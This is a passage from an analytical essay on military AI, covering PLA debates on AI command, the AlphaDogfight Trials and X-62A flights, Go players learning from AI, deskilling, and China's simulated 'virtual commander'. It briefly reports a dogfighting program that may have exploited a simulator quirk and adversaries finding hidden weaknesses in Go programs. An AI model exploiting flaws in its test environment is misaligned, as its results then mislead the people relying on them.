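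The PLA had further reasons to be interested in AI, since it has little recent combat experience and relies heavily on simulation. Kania also describes "skip-echelon command", in which senior officers use modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. Officers who trust their subordinates so little might welcome a machine that let them rely on fewer people. But they might be just as unwilling to let a machine make decisions, and the Communist Party could regard a system it does not fully control as a political risk.

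Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) expected less of AI. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI affects the form of war, they described current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They thought it would improve individual weapons, allow more decentralised networks of forces and speed up the OODA loop, without upsetting nuclear deterrence. "Explicit rules" is an odd description of AlphaGo, since programmers wrote its training procedure but not what its value network learned about the shapes stones form.

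### Chen Hanghui and the battlefield singularity

Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article on AI changing the "rules of the game" on 18 March 2016, three days after the match. Kania cites it for the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the supposed point at which combat moves too fast for human decision. In her account of PLA writing on the subject, commanders would then be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", keeping ultimate authority but not taking part in individual combat decisions, while machines did most of the fighting. In *Hyperwar*, the American analyst Scharre also describes a "singularity" in which people cannot keep up with AI tactics.

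A person's thinking time alone would then exceed the critical time in the Soviet lecturers' 1968 inequality, no matter how fast the computers were.

How close the singularity is depends on the task. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 600 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds, and if the ship's interceptor needs 20 seconds, 30 are left for the decision. An officer can probably approve one shot in that time, but not twenty shots at missiles from several directions, and navies already have defences that can fire automatically within set limits. The colonel's reserve battalion, by contrast, might take an hour to reach the river, so cutting the colonel's decision from five minutes to five seconds would get it there only slightly sooner. A defender of Chen's view could reply that a battle contains thousands of smaller decisions, and that a side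 making each of them sooner could still outpace the other. Even so, air defence would probably reach the singularity long before brigade movements did.

Having a commander on the loop is also less reassuring at such speeds, because a commander who cannot follow the decisions will rarely know which one to stop. The commander's real choice comes earlier, when setting the limits and switching the system on.

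Kania reports no year for the singularity, so the prediction can't be checked as Westmoreland's ten-year prediction can. The official Chinese dates are for other goals. A 2017 government plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and Lee gives 2035 for "full modernization" of the PLA and 2050 for a "world class military". Eastwood, an American lecturer and former infantry officer, thought the machine "brain" Chinese theorists wanted was still decades away.

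### Hu Xiaofeng and the wargames

Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at China's National Defence University, was better placed than most to judge AlphaGo because he was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. In a 2017 review of wargaming, Hu and his colleagues argued that the hard part was simulating intelligent human behaviour. They reduced it to two problems: understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next. They thought AlphaGo's methods offered new opportunities for progress on both, but did not claim that AlphaGo had solved either.

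The first problem hardly exists in Go, because both players see every stone and AlphaGo never had to work out whether a stone was real. A wargame program may first have to infer where the enemy is from a few reports, and then choose a move based on that guess.

Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense says that one practical use Hu was exploring was a smarter "Blue Army", the PLA's name for the opposing force in exercises. Such an opponent could be useful without commanding anything in war, because it would only have to make moves that Chinese officers had not planned for. A bad move would only waste time in the exercise.

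In September 2017, the China Institute of Command and Control sponsored the first national finals in AI and wargaming at the National Defence University. Kania reports that a program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat top human teams at a wargame there by 7 to 1. If the score counts eight separate games, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a program evenly matched with its opponents would win at least seven of them only about 3.5 percent of the time.

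The score is harder to interpret than AlphaGo's because Kania does not give the rules or the players' military experience. If the game showed both sides' forces, the program did not face the first of Hu's problems. If the players had to move many units under a time limit, the program may have won by working faster. The "top" teams may also have been the best of a small field, since this was the contest's first year, whereas Lee had spent two decades beating professionals. The result supports the claim that a program could beat those teams at that game, but it provides very little evidence that one could beat experienced commanders.

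A program that has mastered one wargame may need retraining for another. The Chinese news site Huanqiu's *从手工到智能 我军兵棋系统迈向“人机协同”新阶段*, a report on a later PLA demonstration, describes dozens of wargame systems built on the principle of "one battle, one game". Designers start from common standards and then work out detailed rules for each battle, which makes the games more realistic for officers.

Hu returned to the subject with his colleague Rong Ming in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. The newspaper's editors describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as human-level intelligence. Rong and Hu expect AGI to disrupt war far more than mechanisation or informatization did, mainly because it would speed up science and technology. They give no date for it.

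They doubt that better prediction would make war more predictable. AGI could reduce miscalculation, but its workings are opaque, and accurate forecasts might make leaders overconfident enough to gamble. They also argue that AGI would deter much less without the authority to fire, but that granting this authority would let a machine decide who lives and dies. They conclude that AI must remain under human control.

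Rong and Hu also say that AGI is "fundamentally incapable" of grasping the practical side of war, but they give little argument for this. An AI as intelligent as humans should be able to learn from practice, as officers do. Their claim is more convincing for systems like AlphaGo, which have practised only inside a game.

### The argument from self-play

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examines how far such expectations had spread. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in the Japan Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. He found 132 that discussed intelligentization, 40 of them on military decision-making.

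Some of these articles predict that AI will take over decisions in three phases. First, it helps commanders think, for instance by finding similar cases in the history of war. Next, it turns a commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually whole operational plans. Finally, it runs the process from planning through combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield. AI has an advisory role in the first two phases and a delegated role in the third. The articles cite AI outscoring 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam as evidence that it might also surpass most commanders. The comparison is limited because exam questions are set in advance and have known answers, whereas commanders often have to work out what problem they need to solve.

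Another argument is that AI should be able to predict future wars without studying past ones, because AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned several board games from their rules alone and still surpassed AlphaGo. This would appeal to an army with little experience of war, because its inexperience would no longer be a handicap.

The weakness is that AlphaZero did learn from something. The rules of Go determine exactly what follows from each move and who has won, so every practice game was a real game of Go. No one has such rules for war. An expert quoted in Xinmin Weekly said the method works only for skills where the program can observe everything and the possible states and actions are countable.

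The colonel at the river has to act without most of this. Enemy tanks may be hidden under trees, and the bridge in the north may be a feint. The aim can also change during the battle, if the division decides it needs the battalion intact more than it needs the riverbank. A value network trained to estimate the chance of holding the bank would then be measuring the wrong thing. Practice is also scarce. A brigade holding one full exercise a day would need about 79,000 years to match AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games.

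The program would therefore have to practice in a simulator, and it would learn the simulator's mistakes. If the designers assume that enemy engineers need four hours to build a bridge and they actually need two, the program may hold the reserve back too long. More practice would improve its performance only in the simulated battle. Kania notes that PLA researchers know how hard it is to obtain suitable data, and that armies struggle to collect complete data even on their own forces, let alone an enemy's.

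Hidden information alone does not rule out machine command. By 2019, programs had beaten professionals at poker, where players conceal their cards, and had reached the top rank in StarCraft II, a computer game with hidden armies. These results weaken the claim that machines cannot handle uncertainty. But both games have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, and success at them does not provide an accurate simulator of war or settle what a commander should be trying to achieve.

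Even in Go, an opponent can find situations that training did not cover. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo's policy network had rated very unlikely, and AlphaGo responded badly. Its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, and that estimate fell sharply only about eight moves later. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. An enemy in war would have good reason to search for weaknesses in the same way.

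### Does the PLA overrate AI?

Takagi uses history to argue that it might. In the 1920s, followers of the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombing could break an enemy's will and win a war by itself. But in the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and radar and anti-aircraft guns made bombing much harder. Takagi concludes that theories fail when they assume one technology will decide a war. He finds a similar hope in articles predicting that networks will develop new abilities as they grow, and that AI will invent forms of war in which today's problems no longer matter. One article compares these problems to the horse manure of old London, which disappeared when cars arrived.

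The best reply is that the PLA has published most of the objections itself, which Takagi accepts. The same newspaper warned that battlefield data is incomplete, that enemies falsify it, and that language models give unreliable answers outside their training. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) explained AI's uses and limits to readers of the Chinese navy's newspaper. Lee finds that Chinese assessments often describe the PLA as behind the United States in military AI. The Douhet comparison also fits only part of the literature, since many articles expect AI to speed up staff work or to support people and other weapons, not to win alone.

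An army that knows the risks can still bet too much. Takagi allows that the bet might succeed, and compares it with Germany's use of tanks in 1940. He writes that France had more and better tanks but used them to support infantry, while Germany had begun working out a new way to use them in the 1920s, when the technology was immature. Many historians now doubt that Germany had a settled blitzkrieg theory before the campaign. Douhet's early theory also failed, so the German example shows only that such a theory can succeed.

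Takagi's study also has limits. The optimists and the sceptics in *PLA Daily* may be different people. Takagi writes that Xi Jinping did not mention intelligentization at the 2017 Party congress, but Lee and Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense both quote his call there to accelerate it, so official interest began earlier than Takagi suggests. Most importantly, Takagi does not say how many of the 40 articles on decision-making expect AI to take over the battle and how many expect only faster planning.

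## What fighter pilots learned from an AI opponent

In August 2020 a program beat an American F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. It had learned to fly mostly by fighting other programs. DARPA had organised the contest to make pilots trust such programs. Pilots could also learn from the contest, because the program relied on an attack that they are trained to avoid.

### A simulated fight with an imaginary gun

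The contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials, was a first step in a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution. DARPA (2019) chose dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft, because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome. Tim Grayson, the director of the DARPA office in charge, called dogfighting a "closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn very well, but he thought machines were still a long way from managing a whole battle.

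*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built for the eight competing teams, which ran faster than real time so that the programs could train extensively. Pope, Ide and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's entry and wrote *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) with co-authors including Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA. Under the rules given in that paper, each program received the exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health of both aircraft, with no sensor errors. A fight lasted at most five minutes, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost.

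Neither aircraft fired bullets. Each did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance $d$ of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$\frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

A target at full health survives in the cone for one second at 500 feet and two and a half seconds at 2,000 feet. Keeping it there is hard because the cone is only about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16.

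These rules made a head-on pass extremely dangerous. Two jets flying towards each other at 500 miles per hour each go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in about 1.7 seconds. A program that keeps the other jet in its cone throughout does about 85% of the damage it needs to win. At 400 miles per hour each, it can win on the first pass. Both aircraft can do this at once, so the one with the steadier aim has the advantage.

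### How Heron's program came to attack head-on

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, built the winning program, Falco. It used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said the reward depended mainly on how directly the nose of Falco's aircraft pointed at its opponent and on the distance between them.

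According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 programs that flew in different ways. The magazine describes this as billions of dogfights, but Darcey said it was four billion time steps, which he thought were a tenth of a second each. That would be almost 13 years of flying. He also gave a total of 31 years, so one of his figures is probably wrong. Even 13 years is more than fifty times the flying experience of the pilot Falco faced.

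Heron did not program the head-on attack. According to Darcey, the programs in the league became so good at the usual manoeuvres, in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other, that many fights ended in draws. Programs that attacked on the first pass won more often, and Heron kept the winners. Falco also adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals apparently adjusted theirs fifty times, and Heron's lead developer thought the smoother flying helped Falco hold its aim.

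Lockheed put more of what pilots know into its program than Heron did. It trained three networks to fly in different ways and a fourth to choose among them. One of the three sought the position behind an opponent that pilots call the control zone. Heron beat Lockheed 16 to 4 in the final. This result is weak evidence against using pilots' knowledge, because the programs also differed in their training method and in how often they moved the controls.

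### What the pilot could learn in five fights

Falco's human opponent, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. According to DeMay and colleagues, the designers meant his display to match the information Falco received, but he had to read the display, while Falco received exact numbers. However, he did not feel the physical strain of hard turns.

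If the two had been evenly matched, Falco would have won 5–0 only about 3 percent of the time. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's methods, though it may have depended on the simulator. A commentator at the event, himself a weapons school graduate, called Falco's aim "superhuman" but said the simulation was very different from real F-16 training (Aviation Today, 2020). Javorsek cautioned that the program might have exploited a quirk of the software (The Next Web, 2020). Darcey admitted that perfect information had given Falco a great advantage, and said the aim was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

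American training rules forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or attacking with guns from nearly head-on. Falco broke both rules. They mainly prevent collisions, but the Center for Public Integrity gives a reason that also applies in war: a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The simulated fight ended with the kill, so the winner was in no danger from debris. Banger said that years of training under these rules had left him uncomfortable with such attacks, and that the AI took advantage of this.

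Banger adapted during the five fights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he began by following the rules, then tried to work out Falco's methods, and survived longer in each round but never hit it. In the last fight he flew low, apparently hoping that Falco would drop below the minimum altitude. Earlier versions had done so in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had trained Falco out of it. The organisers did not let the programs learn during the event, so only Banger could adapt. Five fights are too few to show how much he learned, especially as they began at different altitudes.

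Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him, which makes sense if losing the aircraft would not kill anyone. He did not conclude that pilots should copy the attack. A Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone also noticed how efficiently Falco used its energy (its speed and height) and how well it sustained hard turns. Pilots could practise both without breaking any safety rule. Javorsek said he would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the program was making smart decisions.

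Flying beside a program like Falco would be harder than fighting it. Darcey said that Falco accepted no input from humans and would respond badly if it expected a human wingman to attack head-on and he did not.

### Real flights in the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the testers started with defensive flying and worked up to attacks, including head-to-head engagements. The magazine also reported that the aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other. The testers tried live dogfights only after simulations had shown them to be routinely safe.

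Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists the companies involved, including Lockheed and Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021. The flights are good evidence that a trained program can control a real fighter close to another aircraft. But the Air Force did not announce who won the dogfights, so the flights do not show whether Falco's advantage over Banger would hold outside the simulator.

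The forecasts from 2020 have held up fairly well so far. In September 2020 the Secretary of Defense, Mark Esper, said that AI would fly against human pilots in full-size aircraft in 2024, and this happened a few months early. Javorsek estimated that even a finished system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet like the F-16. That would be about 2030, which is still four years away as of late 2026.

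On 2 May 2024, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it, according to a Johns Hopkins APL press release. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he would trust such a system to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight is far too little evidence for that claim, and Kendall was asking Congress at the time to pay for a large fleet of uncrewed aircraft. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, was more modest, saying that dogfighting was just the problem they had to solve to start testing autonomous AI in the air, according to PC Gamer.

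Later work has addressed conditions the simulator left out. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, deals with long-range combat, where sensors give incomplete and partly wrong information. In May and June 2025 the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of an AI program from the German company Helsing. The program manoeuvred against distant targets and cued the pilot to fire.

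### Seventy-one years of Go moves

Banger had about ten minutes with his AI opponent, but professional Go players have had years with theirs and leave a record of every move. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

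The researchers judged the quality of each decision with the Go program KataGo, which simulated 10,000 patterns of play per decision. They compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's best move. For example, if the best move would win 52 percent of the time and the player's move 50 percent, the player gave up two percentage points. A smaller drop means a better decision, regardless of who won the game.

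Each game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data. If that happened at move 10, the game scores 50.

The quality of Go players' decisions barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong Go programs became available. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The researchers estimated how the quality of the first move outside a known sequence changed compared with all other moves, controlling for the player and the move number. The table uses their estimates and sets the quality of other moves before AI at zero.

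| | Before strong AI | After strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves, but afterwards they were only slightly worse on average. So players seem to have become much better at choosing when and how to depart from tradition, and their ordinary moves improved too.

The players may have just memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing the 40 percent or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the quality of the remaining moves still improved. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players even answered better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line. These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but a player could still have memorised a good second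 choice or a move that another program preferred.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the improvement, and KataGo might favour a style that players had picked up from similar programs. But in a natural experiment described in the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to a strong program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones, and that the quality of play began to rise when a free program came out in early 2017. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, which covers a study of nearly 750,000 moves, also links better decisions to play based on AI suggestions.

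Watching AlphaGo win was therefore probably less useful to players than having a similar program at home to check their own games, which could help them even if they had no hope of beating it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

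It is less clear whether people can learn ideas that a program has never put into words. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a method for finding concepts that a chess program uses and humans lack. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated such concepts, along with the program's moves, and all four did better on similar positions afterwards. With so few players and no comparison group, practice alone might explain some of the gain.

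### What a campaign planner would need

People learn well from experience when they get quick feedback, repeat the task many times and can tell a good decision from a lucky one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular enough to learn and people have had enough practice with feedback. A Go professional who trains with the program KataGo has all of these conditions. KataGo rates each move within seconds, and it rates a good move as good even if the player loses the game.

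A fighter pilot in a simulator gets most of the feedback needed to learn from a fight. Fights last minutes, and the pilot can replay them. The score doesn't show which turn lost the fight, but an instructor can often work that out.

A general planning a campaign has few chances to learn from results. Many generals never command in a large war, and those who do may wait months for the result, which also depends on the weather, allies and the enemy's mistakes. If one kind of plan won 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, an army would need to fight nearly 400 campaigns with each to tell them apart reliably from wins and losses alone. Wargames can provide the repetition, but officers and AI programs that train in them would also learn the designers' mistakes.

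Some parts of a campaign are more like Go. A staff can estimate when a convoy will arrive or how long a brigade will take to cross a river, and find out within hours whether it was right. A program could teach officers to estimate better. Teaching the colonel from the earlier example when to commit the reserve would be harder, and teaching a general whether the river was worth defending would be harder still.

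A proper test of what officers learn from an AI opponent would have one group practise against AI and another against people, then give both an unfamiliar scenario. Scores from AI wargames do not measure this learning. CASIA-Prophet's win over human teams, for example, showed that it played better that day, but not whether the losing teams improved afterwards.

### Losing practice in judgement

William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College are more worried that officers will become less capable. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, they warn of "minotaur drift", in which a tool meant to help a staff gradually comes to direct it. The term contrasts with "centaur", a partnership in which the human stays in control. They propose a "neocentaur", which pairs officers with a hybrid of language models and systems that follow explicit rules. They want the hybrid to do calculations,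 such as how much fuel an infantry brigade needs to reach its objective, and would keep purely generative tools that draft courses of action away from some planning staffs.

The essay says its authors tested the model in the classroom and in strategic wargames, but it does not give the number of students, the tasks or any comparison with a group that worked without the tools. It therefore shows that the War College has tried the idea, but not that the idea protects anyone's judgement. The authors also value "deterministic" systems, which give the same answer to the same question. Such systems are easier to check, but they can also give the same wrong answer every time.

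A Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers found that people who use generative AI shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to combining the AI's answers. The workers' answers describe how they work now, but do not measure whether they have lost the ability to work without the tool.

Medicine offers more direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. After AI came into use, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 percent before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. Spotting growths also depends mostly on perception, which may fade faster than the ability to plan.

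In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the Army's Command and General Staff School, make a related argument from Aristotle. They hold that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating, and that officers who routinely defer to a machine will lose that wisdom even if the machine's advice is good. They also accept that an officer who routinely ignores a helpful tool may lack prudence.

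The Go players kept their skill, probably in part because they choose a move before checking it with the program. Professionals have to choose alone in tournaments, which ban outside help. A planning tool, by contrast, usually supplies the first draft. An operations officer in an Army division told Barry or Wilcox that a short-handed staff in a crisis often finds it easier "to edit than create". But staffs that edit may stick too closely to the machine's first plan.

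A staff could copy the Go players by writing its own courses of action before reading the machine's. This would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. A headquarters under attack probably wouldn't have that time, so officers would have to do most of this practice in peacetime, for example at a war college.

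## China's virtual commander and the army newspaper's defence of human authority

A headquarters can run a simulated campaign whenever its computers are free, but generals seldom have time to take part. In *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) of the Joint Operations College at China's National Defence University describe a program, the "virtual commander", that would take the general's place. The press called it the world's first AI commander.

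The Chinese army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has kept printing assurances that no machine can replace a commander. The virtual commander doesn't contradict this as long as the program moves only simulated forces. But some analysts suspect that Xi Jinping, who has removed most of his top generals, hopes AI will make up for their loss in real operations too.

### Too few generals to play

The PLA uses simulations to test its plans for possible wars over Taiwan and in the South China Sea. According to Casawi's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which closely follows a South China Morning Post story, a campaign simulation often needs a human commander to respond to unexpected events, but the PLA has few officers senior enough for this role, and they are busy.

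As an invented example, suppose planners want to test one plan against 20 possible enemy responses, running each 50 times because luck affects the result. At one run a day, the 1,000 runs would occupy a general for nearly three years. If nobody plays the general, the simulated forces may carry on with a plan that has already failed. Jia and colleagues blame poor results in current simulations on the lack of a commander at this level.

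They describe their aim as simulation with "man not in loop", an arrangement that would be alarming in a weapon. In a simulation, the program's mistakes kill nobody, but they could still mislead the officers who use the results to choose a war plan.

### Experience, personality and forgetting

The program draws on naturalistic decision theory, which describes how experienced people decide under pressure. The best-known version comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed fire officers in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as similar to earlier ones, recalled an action that had worked, imagined doing it, and went ahead if they saw no serious problem. By contrast, a brigade staff that follows the textbook compares options, as does AlphaGo.

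The virtual commander works much as Klein's fire officers did, judging by the passages from the paper that Casawi quotes. Its experience is a store of knowledge about past decisions. When the situation changes, it looks for a similar one in the store and quickly builds a plan from it, aiming for one that is satisfactory but not necessarily the best. It also learns from its victories and defeats.

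In an invented example, the virtual commander has landed troops on an island and has just lost half its ferries. Its store holds two earlier landings. In one, the ferries survived and the commander pushed inland at once. In the other, many ferries sank and the commander held the beach until more arrived. The current situation is more like the second case, so the program selects holding the beach as a possible order and checks whether the troops have enough ammunition to wait. If they do, it gives the order without working out whether a quick advance would work better.

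The researchers can adjust the program's personality. By default, it imitates a calm, experienced officer who does not act on impulse. A bolder setting might make it hold the beach with less ammunition in reserve, or advance despite the lost ferries.

The researchers limited the size of the store to imitate forgetting. Once it is full, the program discards some of its contents. If the limit in the example were two landings, a third would replace one of them. If the program discarded the landing where the ferries sank, it might order a quick advance the next time ferries sank.

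Giving the virtual commander human weaknesses on purpose is useful because planners who test a plan with a faultless commander learn little about how it would go under the generals they actually have. DeepMind built AlphaGo to beat the best Go players, whereas Jia and colleagues want to copy a good general accurately. Even complete success would therefore not make their program a better judge than the officers it copies.

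It is unclear how closely the program copies a human commander. In their abstract, Jia and colleagues present a framework with models of the commander's thinking and behaviour, but report no games or scores. Casawi describes the program spotting new threats and making new plans in large wargames, but names no opponents and gives no results. The most useful test would give the program and a group of generals the same hundred situations, and count how often the program's choice fell within the range of the generals' choices.

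The PLA has not fought a major conflict since its war with Vietnam in 1979, as FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) points out. Recent cases in the program's store of experience would therefore have to come mainly from exercises, foreign wars and the simulator itself, whereas Klein's fire officers had learned from real fires.

### The "caged" commander in the press

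The public knows the program mainly from the South China Morning Post. Chen wrote in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the program had "supreme command authority" in wargames and was "strictly confined" to a laboratory, because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The first phrase is probably based on Jia and colleagues' description of the highest-level commander as the "sole core decision-making entity" of an operation. They were describing the post the program fills, and the program itself commands only simulated units. It would have nothing to command outside the simulation, although the word "cage" in the headline suggests that it could get out and take charge.

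Chen also reported that the team saw the project as a "viable" solution to the dilemma posed by AI's military potential and risks. In their abstract, Jia and colleagues claim to solve the problem of running simulations without people.

Later retellings added details. Casawi's version mentions two famous generals, the daring Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao, to illustrate how commanders differ. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* says the program has "various avatars" and mimics the styles of different PLA commanders.

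It was probably not the world's first either. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes an American simulation of joint warfare with a similar component. One model assessed the situation and selected a course of action, and a second biased the choice to reflect a commander's leadership style. Cui, Chu and Li modelled Chinese commanders at the lower, tactical level in *Research on Agent-based Command Decision Simulation*. According to Casawi, Jia's team contrasted its program with the US Army's AI, which serves only as a commander's "virtual staff". But the comparison is between a character in a simulation and a tool for real headquarters.

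The dates also conflict. BGR's *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander* (2024) picked up the Post's story on 18 June 2024, and EurAsian Times dates the paper to May 2024. But the journal, *Command Control & Simulation*, printed the paper by Jia, Ming and Ge in its February 2025 issue. (The press accounts call the journal "Common Control & Simulation".) The subject, lead author and college all match, so this is probably the same paper, put online months before it was printed, though the team may have written two.

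Another reason to be careful with the press version is an earlier Post story about a different paper from the same journal. The Post reported that a Chinese military AI was exchanging messages with commercial language models without human involvement. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of those models, fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) found that there was no military AI. The researchers had proposed one and had typed three prompts into two public chatbots. Jia's program may well be further along, but the press coverage is not enough to establish that.

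### A digital chief of staff for battalions

In April 2026 the press reported on a second Chinese program. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces it to another paper in *Command Control & Simulation*, by researchers affiliated with the PLA and its National University of Defence Technology. The program is for battalion headquarters and combines language models with live battlefield data to identify the most important information the commander lacks.

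Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report, describes the virtual commander's role in a simulated beach landing. As armoured units moved inland, the program detected enemy movements but flagged that the enemy's reserves had not been located, and it recommended sending scouts to look for an ambush. An intelligence officer would do the same job for the colonel at the river by asking where the enemy's other tanks were.

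Digi24 calls the program a "digital chief of staff", which is a fair name. The virtual commander replaces an absent general and gives orders to simulated troops. The battalion program gives advice, and its makers intend it for real operations, where mistakes would do far more harm.

Several reports give a figure of 43 percent for speed, but it has little value without the details of the experiment. Digi24 uses it to mean both that the program decided faster than experienced commanders and that a command team using the program acted faster than before. Neither result would show that the decisions were good, and only the second would matter much to a battalion, because a commander still has to read the advice and decide whether to believe it.

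The researchers compared the program with five military experts who had served for an average of 12 years and had studied amphibious warfare. The group was small, and having studied landings doesn't mean they had commanded a battalion in one. The reports also say the program had a "recall" of over 90 percent under heavy jamming, which they interpret as good memory. In computer science, recall normally means the share of relevant items that a system finds. If the researchers meant that, the figure is hard to judge without one for false alarms, because a program that flagged every report as vital would have perfect recall but be useless.

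The researchers acknowledge a "cold start" problem, in which the program has little information to work from when a commander is new or has no recorded decisions. DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, a Turkish report, adds that the researchers trained it for beach operations and have not tested it thoroughly in cities or mountains. Several outlets wrote that the PLA had already deployed the program, but they describe its performance only in simulations.

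Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến* covers a July 2026 article in which researchers at the university proposed rebuilding an AI course around combat scenarios. Students might train simulated drones to surround a target, and would also discuss weaknesses such as skewed data. The researchers insisted that AI only supports decisions and that final command belongs to people.

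### The commander in *PLA Daily*

*PLA Daily* takes the same position, and a recent study counts how often. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim searched the full texts for Chinese terms related to AI, command and party control, which left about 57,000 articles, then searched these for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as defending the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.

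| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

Most of the increase comes from the growth in writing about AI. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025, so the higher share accounts for only about 36 of the 108 extra ones. The share would not have risen if the search had found just 14 more matches in 2018. The figures do support Lim's more modest claim that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message.

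Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and keywords can mislead. One of Lim's search phrases, "human in the loop", could also appear in an article about American policy or in one that expects the human to leave the loop eventually. Lim describes the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways, not as a close reading of each article.

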